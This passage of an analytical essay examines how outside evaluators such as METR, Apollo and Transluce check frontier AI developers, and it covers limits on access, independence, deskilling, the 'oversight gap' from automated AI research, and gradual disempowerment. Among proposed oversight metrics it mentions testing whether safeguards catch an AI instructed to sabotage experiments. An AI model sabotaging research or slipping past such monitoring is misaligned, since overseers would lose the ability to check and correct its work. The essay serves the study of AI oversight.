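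| What they may disclose about the limits | That redactions occurred, and whether they mattered | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the pilot does not offer comparable access. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including their raw written reasoning, and a selection of internal tests. OpenAI must approve each model and test, and it decides on any request for more. Transluce can appeal to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation, which will also receive the unredacted report.

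Assessors also have limited access to employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Von Arx said this access matters because employees "tell you what you're missing". The Finnish accountants' unknown task shows how hard it is to ask about something nobody has mentioned.

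OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This reply fairly describes a pilot. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and considers the investigations valuable, but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

### Whether outside evaluators are independent enough

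Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need both expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. But people usually acquire that expertise in or near AI companies.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a government that can punish the bank.

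METR's published findings suggest that these ties have not made it useless. It criticised Anthropic's evidence in February's report and again in August's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also says that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, although it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. But published criticism can't show what an evaluator with fewer such ties would have added. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can embarrass a developer but has no power to stop one.

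Money can also draw evaluators towards developers. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. If Goodfire had accepted, one of the few outside groups with this skill would have become part of a company it might examine, even though no one would have lost any skill.

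### Secrecy, cost and deskilling

Deskilling does little to explain why so few people can check frontier models today. If outsiders had lost the skill to judge these models, giving them access to internal documents would achieve little. But METR's small team found weaknesses in Anthropic's arguments after only weeks with such documents, so some outsiders clearly have the skill. Many more might be able to use the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but they can't show that while it is secret.

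Computing costs have a similar effect. Universities cannot afford to train frontier models, so their researchers don't learn what goes wrong during training. Ahmed and colleagues found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. Even specialist evaluators use the developers' resources. OpenAI is paying for Transluce's computing, and Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, though neither evaluator took payment for the work itself.

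Secrecy and cost call for different remedies. More disclosure would help with secrecy, and public computing centres would help with cost. Neither would help if deskilling affected the developers' own researchers, who have the best view of the models, and they began to understand them less, which could still happen.

### The oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) examine how oversight changes when AI does more of the research that produces new AI. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight that research needs and how much it gets. They also distinguish the oversight people achieve from their capacity for it, since a company may have capable reviewers but decide that using them costs too much.

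Automating AI research can widen the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight people can provide. AI systems that do research work faster than people, so they produce more code, experiments and decisions to check. If progress speeds up, each decision also matters more, because the next model may be a bigger step. The company may also employ fewer human researchers. Those who remain do less of the work themselves and may lose what Chan and colleagues call a "ground-level understanding" of the systems, which they need to spot errors. This is the same paradox of supervision that Anthropic's engineers described, applied to AI development.

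Automation can also narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time for checking. AI agents leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can monitor the agents continuously, which human employees would not accept. AI tools may also do some of the checking better or more cheaply than people, and capable agents may make fewer mistakes.

Automating research can narrow or widen the gap between the checking that the work needs and the checking that researchers do, depending on the amounts of each. Suppose 100 researchers each spend eight hours a week checking work that needs 1,000 hours of checking. They supply 800 hours, which leaves a gap of 200. AI agents then take over most of the experiments, and the company keeps 60 researchers who each spend 20 hours a week on checking, for a total of 1,200 hours. That closes the gap if the agents' work needs 1,100 hours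 of checking, but if they produce so much that it needs 3,000, the gap grows to 1,800. If the 60 researchers have also lost touch with the details, they will catch fewer errors per hour than before.

Chan and colleagues present these effects as possibilities to measure, and propose 14 metrics. Several bear directly on deskilling:

- the number and seniority of human researchers at each company
- how researchers divide their time between checking and other work
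- how often AI-written code and analyses turn out to be defective, compared across different levels of human review
- how often the company's safeguards catch an AI that testers have told to sabotage an experiment

Counting researchers is easy but not very informative on its own, since the 60 in the example did more checking than the 100. Tracing defects back to the review that missed them is more informative but takes the most effort. Even then, the company could not tell whether reviewers had lost skill or lacked time unless it also tested them without AI. The proposals for measuring oversight do not include such a test.

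Bot Mutiny reports that METR, in its study, guessed with substantial uncertainty that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If models really improve twice as fast, an eleven-week review covers about twice as much change as it used to and is out of date in half the time.

### When institutions stop needing people

Fewer human researchers would also mean fewer people whose cooperation a company needs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they could not run without human work. A government that taxes workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and one that relies on soldiers and officials has to worry that they might refuse an order. Voting and consumer choice give people influence too, but the need for their labour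 supports both. If AI gradually replaces that labour, people could lose influence over these institutions even if no AI rebels and nobody intends it. Losses in one area could also speed up losses in another, for instance if companies that need few workers use their wealth to shape the law.

This argument does not depend on deskilling. A population could keep all its skills and still lose influence because nobody needs them. Similarly, the operators at GE's plant in Lynn could find errors in a program but had no authority to correct them. Deskilling would make the loss of influence harder to resist, though, since people who cannot judge an AI's decisions without its help would struggle to object to them.

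The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people's influence depends on their labour. Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable political power, because they vote and the law protects their rights. Institutions might keep serving people for similar reasons after most work is automated. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that pensioners live in societies that still depend on other people's work, so their example cannot show what happens when nobody's work is needed. We cannot settle this from history, because every past society has depended on human work.

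Staff at AI companies are a small-scale example of people who have influence because they are needed. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was reinstated within days. The episode shows how much power staff can have over a developer, but also that they may not use it for oversight, since they overruled the board that was supposed to supervise him. A company that relied on AI for most of its research could have let them leave.

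Staff can also tell outsiders what they have seen. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that, without effective government oversight, people like them were among the few who could hold the companies accountable. They asked the companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism.

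A problem is more likely to come out when more people know about it. If 200 employees know of a serious danger and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If only 20 know, the chance falls to about 18 percent. Real employees influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but a smaller staff would still include fewer people who might report the danger. Logs of what AI agents did could make up for some of this if someone outside management is allowed to read them.

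Employees who resign to speak out can talk more freely, but they no longer see what the company is doing, and their knowledge becomes outdated sooner when progress is faster. The company also loses someone who was willing to object. Former staff remain useful as critics because they know what an outsider should ask to see. Mowshowitz reports that former safety researchers at OpenAI found the conditions of the new pilots unacceptable.

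### Whether new checkers can make up for the loss

More people are now trying to check frontier models, which is the best reason to doubt that society is losing its ability to do so. METR, Apollo and Transluce do work that hardly existed as an occupation a few years ago. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. People have been building oversight skills while workers in other occupations worried about deskilling.

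Having more evaluators will help less if they all train in the same places and work on the developers' terms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings when they make decisions. Giving evaluators more access also creates risks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public AI models, though it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. A developer can reasonably worry about sharing its secrets with many small organisations.

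Laws can make some of this information available without a developer's consent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments also collect confidential figures, such as on the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions, and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Such rules would inform people who already have the skill to use the information, but they would not teach that skill to others, and a regulator would gain little from receiving more reports than it can read.

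Wider public scrutiny can work even when much of the evidence is secret. According to NPR, METR's findings on the speed of Anthropic's research raised concern in the field about how close companies are to AI that builds its own successors, and some people called for new regulation. People could ask what the government planned to do about METR's conclusion without being able to reproduce its analysis.

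But those readers were relying on one evaluator's judgement. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. METR also did much of its data analysis with AI models that Anthropic let it use for free, so a weakness in those models could have affected its check on Anthropic. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. A second team with the same access and different tools could test METR's reading. Anthropic currently decides whether to admit such a team, though for models sold in the EU, the European Commission could appoint one without Anthropic's permission.
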